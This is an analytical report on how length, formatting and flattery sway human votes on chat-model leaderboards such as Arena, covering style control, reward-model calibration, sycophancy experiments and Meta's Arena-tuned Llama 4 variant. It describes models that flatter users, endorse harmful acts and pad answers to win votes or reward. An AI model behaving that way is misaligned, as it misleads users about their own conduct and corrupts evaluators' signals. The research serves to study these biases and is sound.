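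Extra length matters more for short answers than for long ones. Among answers shorter than this data's median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Voters seem to penalize answers that are too short much more than they reward longer ones.

Bold text also matters less in longer conversations. With all features included, its effect was 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after two or more. The effects of length and vocabulary variety changed much less. Visible structure may help most when voters know little else about the two models and haven't yet seen how each handles a follow-up. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or have received different answers.

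The averages also hide differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold had a positive estimate in all fourteen subjects the researchers tested, but its estimate for translation tasks was negative, though not clearly different from zero. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks using crude keyword rules, which left about a third of them unclassified. A single adjustment for the whole leaderboard can't reflect differences between tasks.

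Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The effect is just as visible on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses a simpler adjustment and different data. On 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Benchmark comparisons did not support the adjustment, though people who expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top may take its adjusted rank as proof that it works. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes, and the formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had scores for 38 of the same models. Its rank correlation with the Compar:IA ranking was 0.72 before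 any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

There is no sign that adjusting for style brings the ranking closer to these benchmarks, as it should if style only distracted voters from capability. But the differences are too uncertain to show that the adjustment moves the ranking further away. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't matched to the Epoch index, so that comparison can't show whether their large moves were justified. Benchmarks also miss much of what people want from a chat answer, such as clarity.

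### Smaller arenas

*RSI Arena* shows how strongly length can predict votes when some models write very little. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same NVIDIA base model into a chat assistant, then collected votes on the assistants' answers at a conference and online in October 2026. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

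Some short answers probably lost because they were incomplete. The lowest-rated model's median answer was 473 characters long, and a fifth of its answers were under 150. Huang and colleagues think people preferred complete and detailed answers, which is a more charitable explanation than a preference for length itself.

The researchers also fitted Arena's style-control model to the 795 valid votes from battles without web search. Lists had a weight of 0.29, bold 0.22, length 0.17 (with a margin of error that included zero) and headers about zero. A second round with retrained models and 1,096 votes gave a different order, with length at 0.39, lists at 0.22, headers at 0.12 and bold at about zero. With so few votes, the regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that occur together. Their combined effect was clear, however, as style control cut the spread between the agents'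 models from 365 points to 208 in the first round.

Length doesn't predict votes everywhere. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-play answers, and the longer one won only 51% of the time. The annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have made them less responsive to length. The two answers were also usually close in length, with a median difference of three tokens, so annotators had little difference to respond to.

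### Why the 2024 and 2026 figures don't compare

In the units of the French study, Arena's 2024 weight for length is a 28% rise in the odds, compared with 8.3% in the French study itself. The two calculations differ too much to conclude from this gap that voters have lost much of their liking for long answers.

LMSYS used relative differences between answers, while Zilinskas and colleagues used raw ones. If one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, the relative difference is 1/1, or 1. With thirty bold phrases against none, it is 30/30, which is also 1, although the raw difference rises from 1 to 30. Relative differences may therefore underrate heavy formatting, which could be one reason bold looked so weak in 2024 and so much stronger in the French data.

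The French regression also includes vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length and so lower the estimated effect of length. Length is measured in standard deviations, which depend on the models competing, so one unit isn't the same amount of text on both sites. *RSI Arena* uses the 2024 formula, but its standard deviations come from an unusual set of models.

Estimates from one site and one method are a better guide to change over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the style weights as fairly stable. The period is short, but there is no sign in it that voters were quickly tiring of any measured feature.

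### An aggregate voter with rising standards

The aggregate voter can change in other ways even when the weights are stable. Chen and colleagues found the steady rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged models. They describe a voter as having an opinion of each answer and a minimum standard. The voter rejects both answers if neither meets the standard, and otherwise picks the better one.

When someone using the same voter code judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 2.3 percentage points a month. New voters were also harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier new voters had been. Voters rejected both answers in roughly a fifth of battles at both the start and the end of the period, even though the average model of August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023.

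Pooling several years of votes therefore gives developers an outdated standard for what counts as an acceptable answer. Preferences between two answers seem to change less over time. But the stability that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 followed a fall in the stronger model's share of decisive votes during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The overall share can also stay flat while the shares for some pairs of models move in opposite directions.

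When voters' standards rise, one model's lead over another can shrink even if voters' preference between the two stays the same. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of them. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model leads by 75 rating points. If 8% of all votes then switch from picking a winner to "both are bad", and the stronger model still gets two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, its lead drops to 66 points.

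Chen and colleagues didn't estimate the effects of style, and their data can't show why voters became harsher. Voters may have come to expect more, or they may have started to read more closely and notice more mistakes. Voters who read more closely might be harder to win over with headings and bold text, while those who simply expect more might still like them.

### Bias, or part of a good answer?

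Some adjustments to a leaderboard are easy to defend. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two the site made in May, after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to correct for each. An answer is no better for being on the left, so removing that advantage discards no information about quality.

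Length and formatting are harder to separate from quality. To illustrate the need for style control, LMSYS contrasted a terse model that gets things right with a flowery one that is weaker on substance but formats its answers attractively. It also acknowledged that explaining the steps of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better. LMArena has since described tone and formatting as components of human preference, alongside helpfulness. On that view, a model deserves the votes it wins through clear formatting.

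Ordinary votes can't show whether voters like bold text itself or the good organization that may come with it. Suppose voters like bold text for its own sake, enough to give an answer with more of it 52.6% of the votes against an otherwise equal one. The regression would give bold text the same weight if voters didn't care about it but preferred well-organized answers by that margin, and models used more bold in those answers. Subtracting that weight would remove a bias if voters like the bold itself, but would penalize good work if they like the organization.

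Accounting for which model wrote a response doesn't separate the effect of formatting from that of content, since the same model may format more heavily when its answer has more content. Zilinskas and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.60 between how heavily models formatted and their raw ratings. Better models may format more, or formatting may have raised their ratings. More votes of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

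A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of bold text. Arena could take an answer, prepare a second version without the bold, and choose at random which version each voter sees. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference in the votes must come from the bold. If voters compared the two versions directly, about 2,900 decisive votes, a tiny fraction of Arena's total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 52.6% preference. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown (the simple markup that chat models use for formatting). Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments.

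Existing comparisons of this sort are very small. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one answer in markdown and the other in prose, and chose markdown 57% of the time. With only 60 judgments, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so they may have had no preference. On the same pairs, four of five AI judges chose markdown more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 points. Replacing human voters with AI judges could therefore lead a developer to produce a model that formats more heavily than people want.

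Length is harder to randomize, because extra words add content. In 99.3% of the original pairs in the data behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the one generated to be better. The researchers then produced long versions of the weaker texts and had 12 people compare them with the better ones. But the long versions could contain useful new analysis, and rewriting could change their quality in other ways, so the test didn't isolate length.

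A clean experiment on bold text would leave part of the dispute open unless it also tested how well people understood each version. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. If bold text does the same for chat answers, people who vote for it are choosing something that helps them, even when the wording is the same as in the plain version.

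## What training on pooled preferences does to style

Vote statistics can show that longer answers and answers with more bold text tend to win, but not that training on the votes makes a model write that way. Testing this requires experiments that change the comparisons a reward model learns from, the reward itself, or the answer a person reads. The evidence is strongest for length, because researchers have measured models' answers before and after tuning. For bold text and emoji, they have mostly shown what reward models learn to prefer. The best experiments on flattery changed what people read and recorded how they rated it. They show an incentive to train flattering models, but they don't show that training produces them.

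### Early experiments on length, formatting and agreement

By 2023, several teams had noticed that tuned models wrote longer answers, and most attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They took small Llama models already trained on example answers and tuned them against reward models in three settings. The WebGPT setting used human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes on technical answers from StackExchange, which are pooled votes much like Arena's. RLCD used artificial comparisons, in which a language model had been prompted to write one good reply and one bad one.

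| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before tuning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Tuned model's win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Same, with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To get the third row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, the tuned model's answers scored barely higher than the starting model's in the same band, which suggests that tuning did little to improve answers of a given length. The 2% is uncertain, because the tuned answers were so much longer that few bands contained answers from both models. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the lengths overlap more, and the shares were then 15%,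 57% and 19%. Length still explained most of the gain in two of the three settings. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The last row comes from a cruder test, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The resulting models won about as often against the starting model as those tuned with a learned reward. However, the winners were picked by AI judges imitating human annotators, and such judges may themselves be biased toward long answers.

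But the judges didn't always prefer longer answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model tuned for length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Training it without the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the average to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged padding, so the model had to reach the length target by writing more descriptive answers. If so, a reward for length can also improve content, at least in a model whose answers start out short.

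The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. Tuning then used a penalty weight of 0.04, which in the ideal formula multiplies every reward gap by 25. A slight preference for length in the data can therefore grow in the reward model and again in the chat model.

Reward models pick up formatting preferences just as easily. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added deliberately biased comparisons to the training data and found that less than 1% of such data gave a reward model a marked preference for a format. Chat models could exploit that preference, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the result shows how sensitive reward models are to it, but not how much bias ordinary votes contain.

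In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that answers were more likely to win when they matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimizing answers against a reward model increased some but not all forms of sycophancy, at the expense of truth.

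### Fine-tuning on Arena data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested what a model gains from training on Arena data. Their paper is best known for criticizing private testing on Arena, and many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete there. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the mix of examples. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Arena battles supplied none of the examples in the first run, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

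The researchers then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
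| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. If GPT-4o's verdicts were Arena votes, the total gain would be about 204 points, and about 154 of them would come from the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because they did not try to find the best mix or training settings.

They interpret the contrast with MMLU as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The drop on MMLU is small and doesn't grow steadily with the share of Arena data, so it is weak evidence that general knowledge suffered. MMLU's multiple-choice questions also don't measure how a model writes, so the same pattern would appear whether the model had learned to explain things better to ordinary users or to decorate its answers.

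Familiar prompts could explain part of the gain. In conversations that Cohere received through Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena's users also submit many puzzles and mathematics and coding questions, and practice on these should help with more of the same. Style could explain another part, because GPT-4o may have favoured longer or more formatted answers. Singh and colleagues don't report the length, formatting or tone of their three models' answers, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

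The experiment also provides little evidence about the votes themselves, because this sort of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, whereas preference tuning teaches it to produce winning answers rather than losing ones. It does show that training on Arena data made a model much better at Arena-like prompts, according to an AI judge. Measuring the length and formatting of the three models' answers, and repeating the contest on open-ended prompts from another source, would give a much better idea of how much of that improvement was due to style.

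### Calibrating reward models to arena scores

A developer can also use Arena without any of its prompts or answers, by adjusting a reward model to match the public scores. To find mismatches, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, first had five open reward models score many chat models' answers to 805 prompts, then compared the average rewards with the chat models' arena scores. Chat models with higher arena scores generally received higher rewards, but some received far more reward than their arena scores would justify.

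The reward models most overvalued Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that outside researchers had tuned on preferences, and sometimes scored it above much stronger models. Other overvalued models had also been tuned on preferences. They tended to do well with AI judges too, even after an adjustment for length, so length can't be the whole explanation. Preference tuning seems to have given these models habits that reward models rate more highly than Arena's voters do.

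The calibration has four steps:

1. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores every answer.
2. The two models' arena scores give the win rate that Gemma ought to have.
3. The researchers add one number, Δ, to all of Gemma's rewards, and choose it so that the average predicted win rate matches the one from Arena.
4. They pick the winner of each pair again using the adjusted rewards, and train the reward model on the new winners and losers.

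Suppose the arena scores imply that Gemma should win 40% of the time, but the reward model predicts 78%. Δ is then negative, which lowers the reward of every Gemma answer by the same amount. Gemma answers that were narrowly ahead now lose, while those far ahead still win.

This makes the aggregate voter the target, and Δ can't reflect disagreement among users. The calibration also assumes that a win rate from Arena's prompts applies to a different set of prompts. That looks doubtful, because the mismatch between reward model and arena score varied by task, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions on the researchers' scale. Using a separate Δ for each type of task improved the results a little further.

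RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two subtly different answers in a variety of styles. The calibration raised the accuracy of one reward model, Skywork, from 69.9% to 71.5% overall and from 68.7% to 73.9% on chat questions. The same extra training without Δ changed almost nothing. Gains for the other reward models were smaller, and the one that had disagreed least with Arena became slightly worse.

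Zhu and colleagues conclude that calibration makes reward models less sensitive to style, but in their own results four of the five calibrated models were less accurate than with the same training without Δ on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The fifth model, Skywork, improved from 47.6% to 49.3%. All five calibrated models still picked the worse answer more than half the time.

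The clearest changes in style appear in the training data. The researchers divided how often each feature occurred in winning answers by how often it occurred in losing ones. They also compared the average length of winning and losing answers.

| Feature | Ratio before calibration | Ratio after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 2.38 | 0.61 |
| Bold | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Exclamation marks | 1.17 | 1.21 |
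| Lists | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Length | 1.05 | 1.06 |

This doesn't show that Arena's voters dislike emoji or bold text, because the calibration uses no information about either. It only turns some of Gemma's wins into losses, so a feature becomes rarer among winners if those Gemma answers contained more of it than the GPT-4o-mini answers that replaced them. The emoji ratio also comes from only about 500 occurrences in the dataset, compared with about 30,000 for bold.

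The table suggests that a reward model can push a chat model further towards emoji than Arena's results for whole models would support. Whether this happens in practice has to be checked in the tuned chat model. Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. Its score rose from 72.1% to 74.5% with the calibrated reward model, and to 72.3% with the original one. Calibration brought a modest benefit, but the score doesn't measure how much the model uses emoji or bold text.

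### Flattery and the people who rate it

Flattery is harder to measure than length or bold text because a researcher needs some idea of how much approval the user deserved. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used other people's judgments as the standard. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts in which users described something they had done or planned to do, and had an AI judge label whether each reply endorsed the action.

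On average the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts came in three sets:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The human rate was zero by design, because the researchers picked posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
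- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The gaps appear to be in percentage points, since the researchers measured each model's distance from the human rate. For the first and third sets, they left out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model had only 885 usable replies to the requests for advice (29% of the prompts) and 1,432 to the harmful statements (22%). The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts is therefore a share of the usable replies, not of all replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that the findings held when the researchers also counted implicit approval.

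Much of the human baseline comes from Reddit, whose users may be harsher or more American in their norms than the people who ask chat models for advice. The models, which included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, are no longer current. Since the researchers tested only finished models, this part of the work can't show that preference tuning made them agreeable.

The experiments randomly assigned 2,405 participants in the United States to see different kinds of answer, so they can test cause and effect. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chat model that was set up either to take their side or to challenge it.

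All outcomes below are differences on a seven-point scale between people who got the sycophantic version and those who got the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
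| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated answers higher when those answers made them less willing to apologize or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

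The live chats are the most realistic part of the study but the hardest to interpret. Nobody outside the conversation had judged those conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and reassuring them may have done no harm. The imagined disputes provide stronger evidence because there was at least a consensus about who was at fault.

The live-chat ratings give a rough measure of developers' incentive to make models sycophantic. Their margin of error implies that quality ratings varied by about 1.4 points among people who had used the same version. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random user of the sycophantic model would rate it higher than a random user of the critical model would rate theirs about 59% of the time. That is close to the 58% preference in the earlier examples, which tuning at β = 0.1 could turn into something the model does almost every time.

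But Arena votes may not favour flattery by the same margin. Each participant in the experiments saw one kind of answer, while an Arena voter sees two answers side by side, and a fawning answer might look worse next to a frank one. The experiments' setup is closer to that of the thumbs-up ratings companies collect in their own products.

The study also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It compared approval only with criticism, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of being criticized. A model that asked good questions without taking sides might lose much less.

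One experiment tested flattery and friendliness separately. Half of its participants read replies in a warm, human-like tone and the other half read neutral, machine-like ones. Approving replies raised both the quality ratings and people's belief that they were right. Tone had no clear effect on either, though with about 800 participants the experiment could have missed a small one. In the other experiment with imagined disputes, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher, but those who believed an AI had written it were not visibly less influenced by it. A developer who makes a model's tone less warm may therefore leave its flattery, which is more consequential, unchanged.

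### Removing a bias and paying for it

Developers who know about a bias can try to train it out. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of keeping answers short. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during tuning cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the AI judges still preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary tuned model's 49% of the time, close to an even split. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and the win rate was 41%.

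A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model cut WebGPT answers to 120 tokens at a win rate of 45%. Subtracting reward for longer answers worked only on RLCD, and in the other two settings the reward failed to rise during training. No change to the tuning stage kept answers as short as the starting model's. The judges may favor longer answers, so some of the drop in win rates may reflect that bias rather than worse answers.

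Changing the reward model's training data addresses the length bias more directly. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often moved the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. Adding artificial comparisons to the data reduced the correlation only to 0.35, but accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. On Stack, the same method lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.37 and raised accuracy from 70% to 72.6%. In these data, developers could remove about a third to a half of the correlation without losing accuracy, but not all of it.

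Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, point out that removing an AI judge's preference for a feature that people also value can widen the gap between the judge and people. If people choose bold text 60% of the time and a judge chooses it 62% of the time, removing the judge's preference entirely lowers its rate to 50% and widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 10. Their method uses a small set of human labels to estimate how much a judge's preference for each feature differs from people's, and corrects only that difference.

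By that standard, calibrating to arena scores may overcorrect for emoji. After calibration, emoji were more common in losing answers than in winning ones, although the French voters Zilinskas and colleagues studied slightly favoured them. Even a correction that matched the average human preference exactly would still give the average amount of emoji to people who want none.

Matching human ratings is the wrong goal for reducing flattery, because people give flattering answers higher ratings. Less flattering models are not hard to build. Cheng and colleagues made one for their live chats, but its users thought its answers were worse, trusted it less and were less inclined to come back. The researchers therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released. Developers could also reward outcomes that take longer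 to measure, such as whether users still think the advice was good a month later, but they would have to accept lower immediate ratings.

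## The Llama 4 variant tuned for Arena, April 2025

Meta released two downloadable Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week later, the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd.

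The Llama 4 case is the closest public comparison of one model with and without tuning for Arena's voters. It isn't a real experiment because Meta hasn't published how the two versions differed in training.

### Two models called Maverick

The announcement took only half a sentence to say that the Arena entry was an experimental version of Maverick, so it was easy to assume the score belonged to the downloadable model. People who tried the downloadable model soon noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that this was true even with the system prompt (standing instructions for the model) that Meta recommended. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled the Arena version as optimized for conversation, and its name on Arena ended in "Experimental", but readers were not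 told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement copied to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Arena promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking and to update its policies.

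The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 12 April that the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. The gap of thirty places between the two Mavericks need not mean a large difference in score, because many models on the list had similar scores, according to the Decoder. Even if the two were 150 points apart, the downloadable one would win about 30% of their battles.

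Meta admitted the customization but played it down. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that also did well on Arena. According to The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on public implementations that still needed a few days of adjustment. His denial has little bearing on the Arena score, because a developer can tune a model to please Arena's voters without seeing their questions.

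Mark Zuckerberg was more direct a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He offered this as a reason to distrust such rankings. It is the clearest statement from Meta that the tuning was deliberate, though Zuckerberg had a motive for saying it, since it makes the released model's low rank look like a choice.

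### The answers that won

The Decoder described the experimental version's answers in the published battles as consistently longer and more formatted than those of its rivals, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the user for an insightful question. The reader said many answers to simple questions ran to more than 1,000 words and reached the actual answer after 500 words at best, with emoji, pointless numbered lists and unnecessary bold text, all in a "wacky" persona.

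That is an annoyed reader's impression, not a count, and neither description mentions headings specifically. Arena published the text of the battles, so it would not be hard to count the words, emoji and opening compliments.

Of the variant's features, the compliments have the least certain effect on votes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving of people's conduct raised ratings, while a warm tone had no clear effect. Praise for a question falls somewhere between the two. Voters may have liked the opening compliment, ignored it, or tolerated it because they liked the rest of the answer.

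Surge AI, a data-labelling company that is very critical of Arena, gives an example of the tuned Maverick's response to "what time is it?" The response offered several bulleted options, with bold text and emoji, but never gave the time. Surge AI doesn't say whether the example comes from the published battles, and it doesn't show a competing answer. A plain model with no access to a clock might say in one sentence that it can't tell the time and suggest looking at the corner of the screen.

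Neither answer contains the time. Someone who wanted to know it would probably prefer the short reply, which is quicker to read, or vote that both are bad. But a visitor to Arena may have asked just to see what the models would do, and could think the bulleted answer shows more effort, or is at least more fun. Longer answers tend to win in general, but we can't tell from that which one would win here, because the extra words can add information on most prompts, and here there is almost none to add.

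The reader on thezvi also speculated that such long answers do well because users, who would notice a wrong sum if they read it first, may miss it deep in a long answer. If that is right, length not only pleases voters but also makes their votes a worse guide to whether the answer was correct. This would be easy to test by placing the same mistake at the top of some answers and deep inside others.

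### Second to fifth under style control

With style control, which wasn't yet the default, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, the Decoder reported. Style control re-estimates every model's score, and only gaps between models on the same list are meaningful, so the 110-point difference from Maverick's original 1417 doesn't measure the value of style.

The style adjustment lowered the experimental Maverick by three places, a small drop compared with the thirty places that separated the two Mavericks. The tuning may have improved the answers in ways that voters valued apart from their formatting. The adjustment also probably missed much of the style, since the experimental Maverick dropped again when Arena began adjusting for emoji and tone as well.

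The adjustment also understates extreme length because it uses relative differences. Against a rival's 100-word answer, a 1,000-word answer has a relative difference of 900/1,100, or 0.82, and doubling the longer answer to 2,000 words raises the difference only to 0.90. The model ranked fifth after this partial correction, and it could have ranked higher or lower on content alone.

### The best of 27

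Meta had also been testing many unreleased models on Arena. Singh and colleagues scraped a sample of Arena battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 of these models on the main text ranking, all in March, and another 16 on the ranking for vision models, for a total of 43. Over the same period, Google had 10 private models in the main arena, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

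The Leaderboard Illusion was written without access to the scores of the 27 models Meta tested privately, so it isn't known whether the experimental Maverick scored highest or whether Meta used the scores to choose it. But testing that many versions and publishing only the highest score can raise the published score even if the versions are equally good.

Suppose Meta had entered 27 identical copies of one model. Each copy's measured score would differ from the true one by a random error, because different people vote on different prompts. If the errors follow a bell curve, a given copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

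1 − 0.97725^27 = 0.46

or nearly one in two. The average error of the highest scorer among n copies, measured in standard errors, is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For n = 27 this comes to 2.00. Picking the top scorer would therefore overstate the model's true score by two standard errors on average.

If a model wins about half its battles against rivals with well-established scores, its win rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points after 2,000 votes without ties. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, so the model's score has a standard error of about 7.8 points.

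| Identical copies tested | Average error of the highest score (standard errors) | In points, 2,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the two-copy version on Arena itself by entering the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. It is still enough to move a model several places up the list if its developer can publish the higher score and drop the other.

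In practice, a developer's versions differ. In the earlier example, the versions have equally good content, but differences in style spread their true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 2,000 votes each, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the highest of 27 measured scores will on average be about 34 points above the group's mean. About 27 of those points come from a style that voters prefer, and the other 7 come from luck.

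With unlimited votes, luck would play no part, and the developer would always pick the version with the most popular style. That version would have a real advantage averaging 30 points, none of it from training on votes.

Companies also collect users' prompts through private tests. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company with 27 versions can collect a great many prompts from Arena's visitors and train on them.

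### Arena's reply

Arena first responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that developers can't simply report their highest test score, because Arena publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison thought this missed the point. If a company can test dozens of models and release the one that scores best, Arena gives it a reason to game the ranking, and the public never sees how the others scored. Arena's response also fits the Llama 4 case poorly, because in April the ranking had included a score for a version that Meta hadn't released.

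LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* later gave a longer answer, which put the benefit of private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above, which assumes that every vote picks a winner, gives 14 points for that case. Votes without a winner add less noise, and if they make up four votes in ten, the figure falls to 11. Arena's estimate therefore looks right for the part of the benefit that comes from luck.

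It also had a fair complaint about a simulation in the paper, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed scores vary between versions. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which is hard to reconcile. A gain of 100 points from picking the best of 10 would require the scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than the random error in a score based on a few thousand votes.

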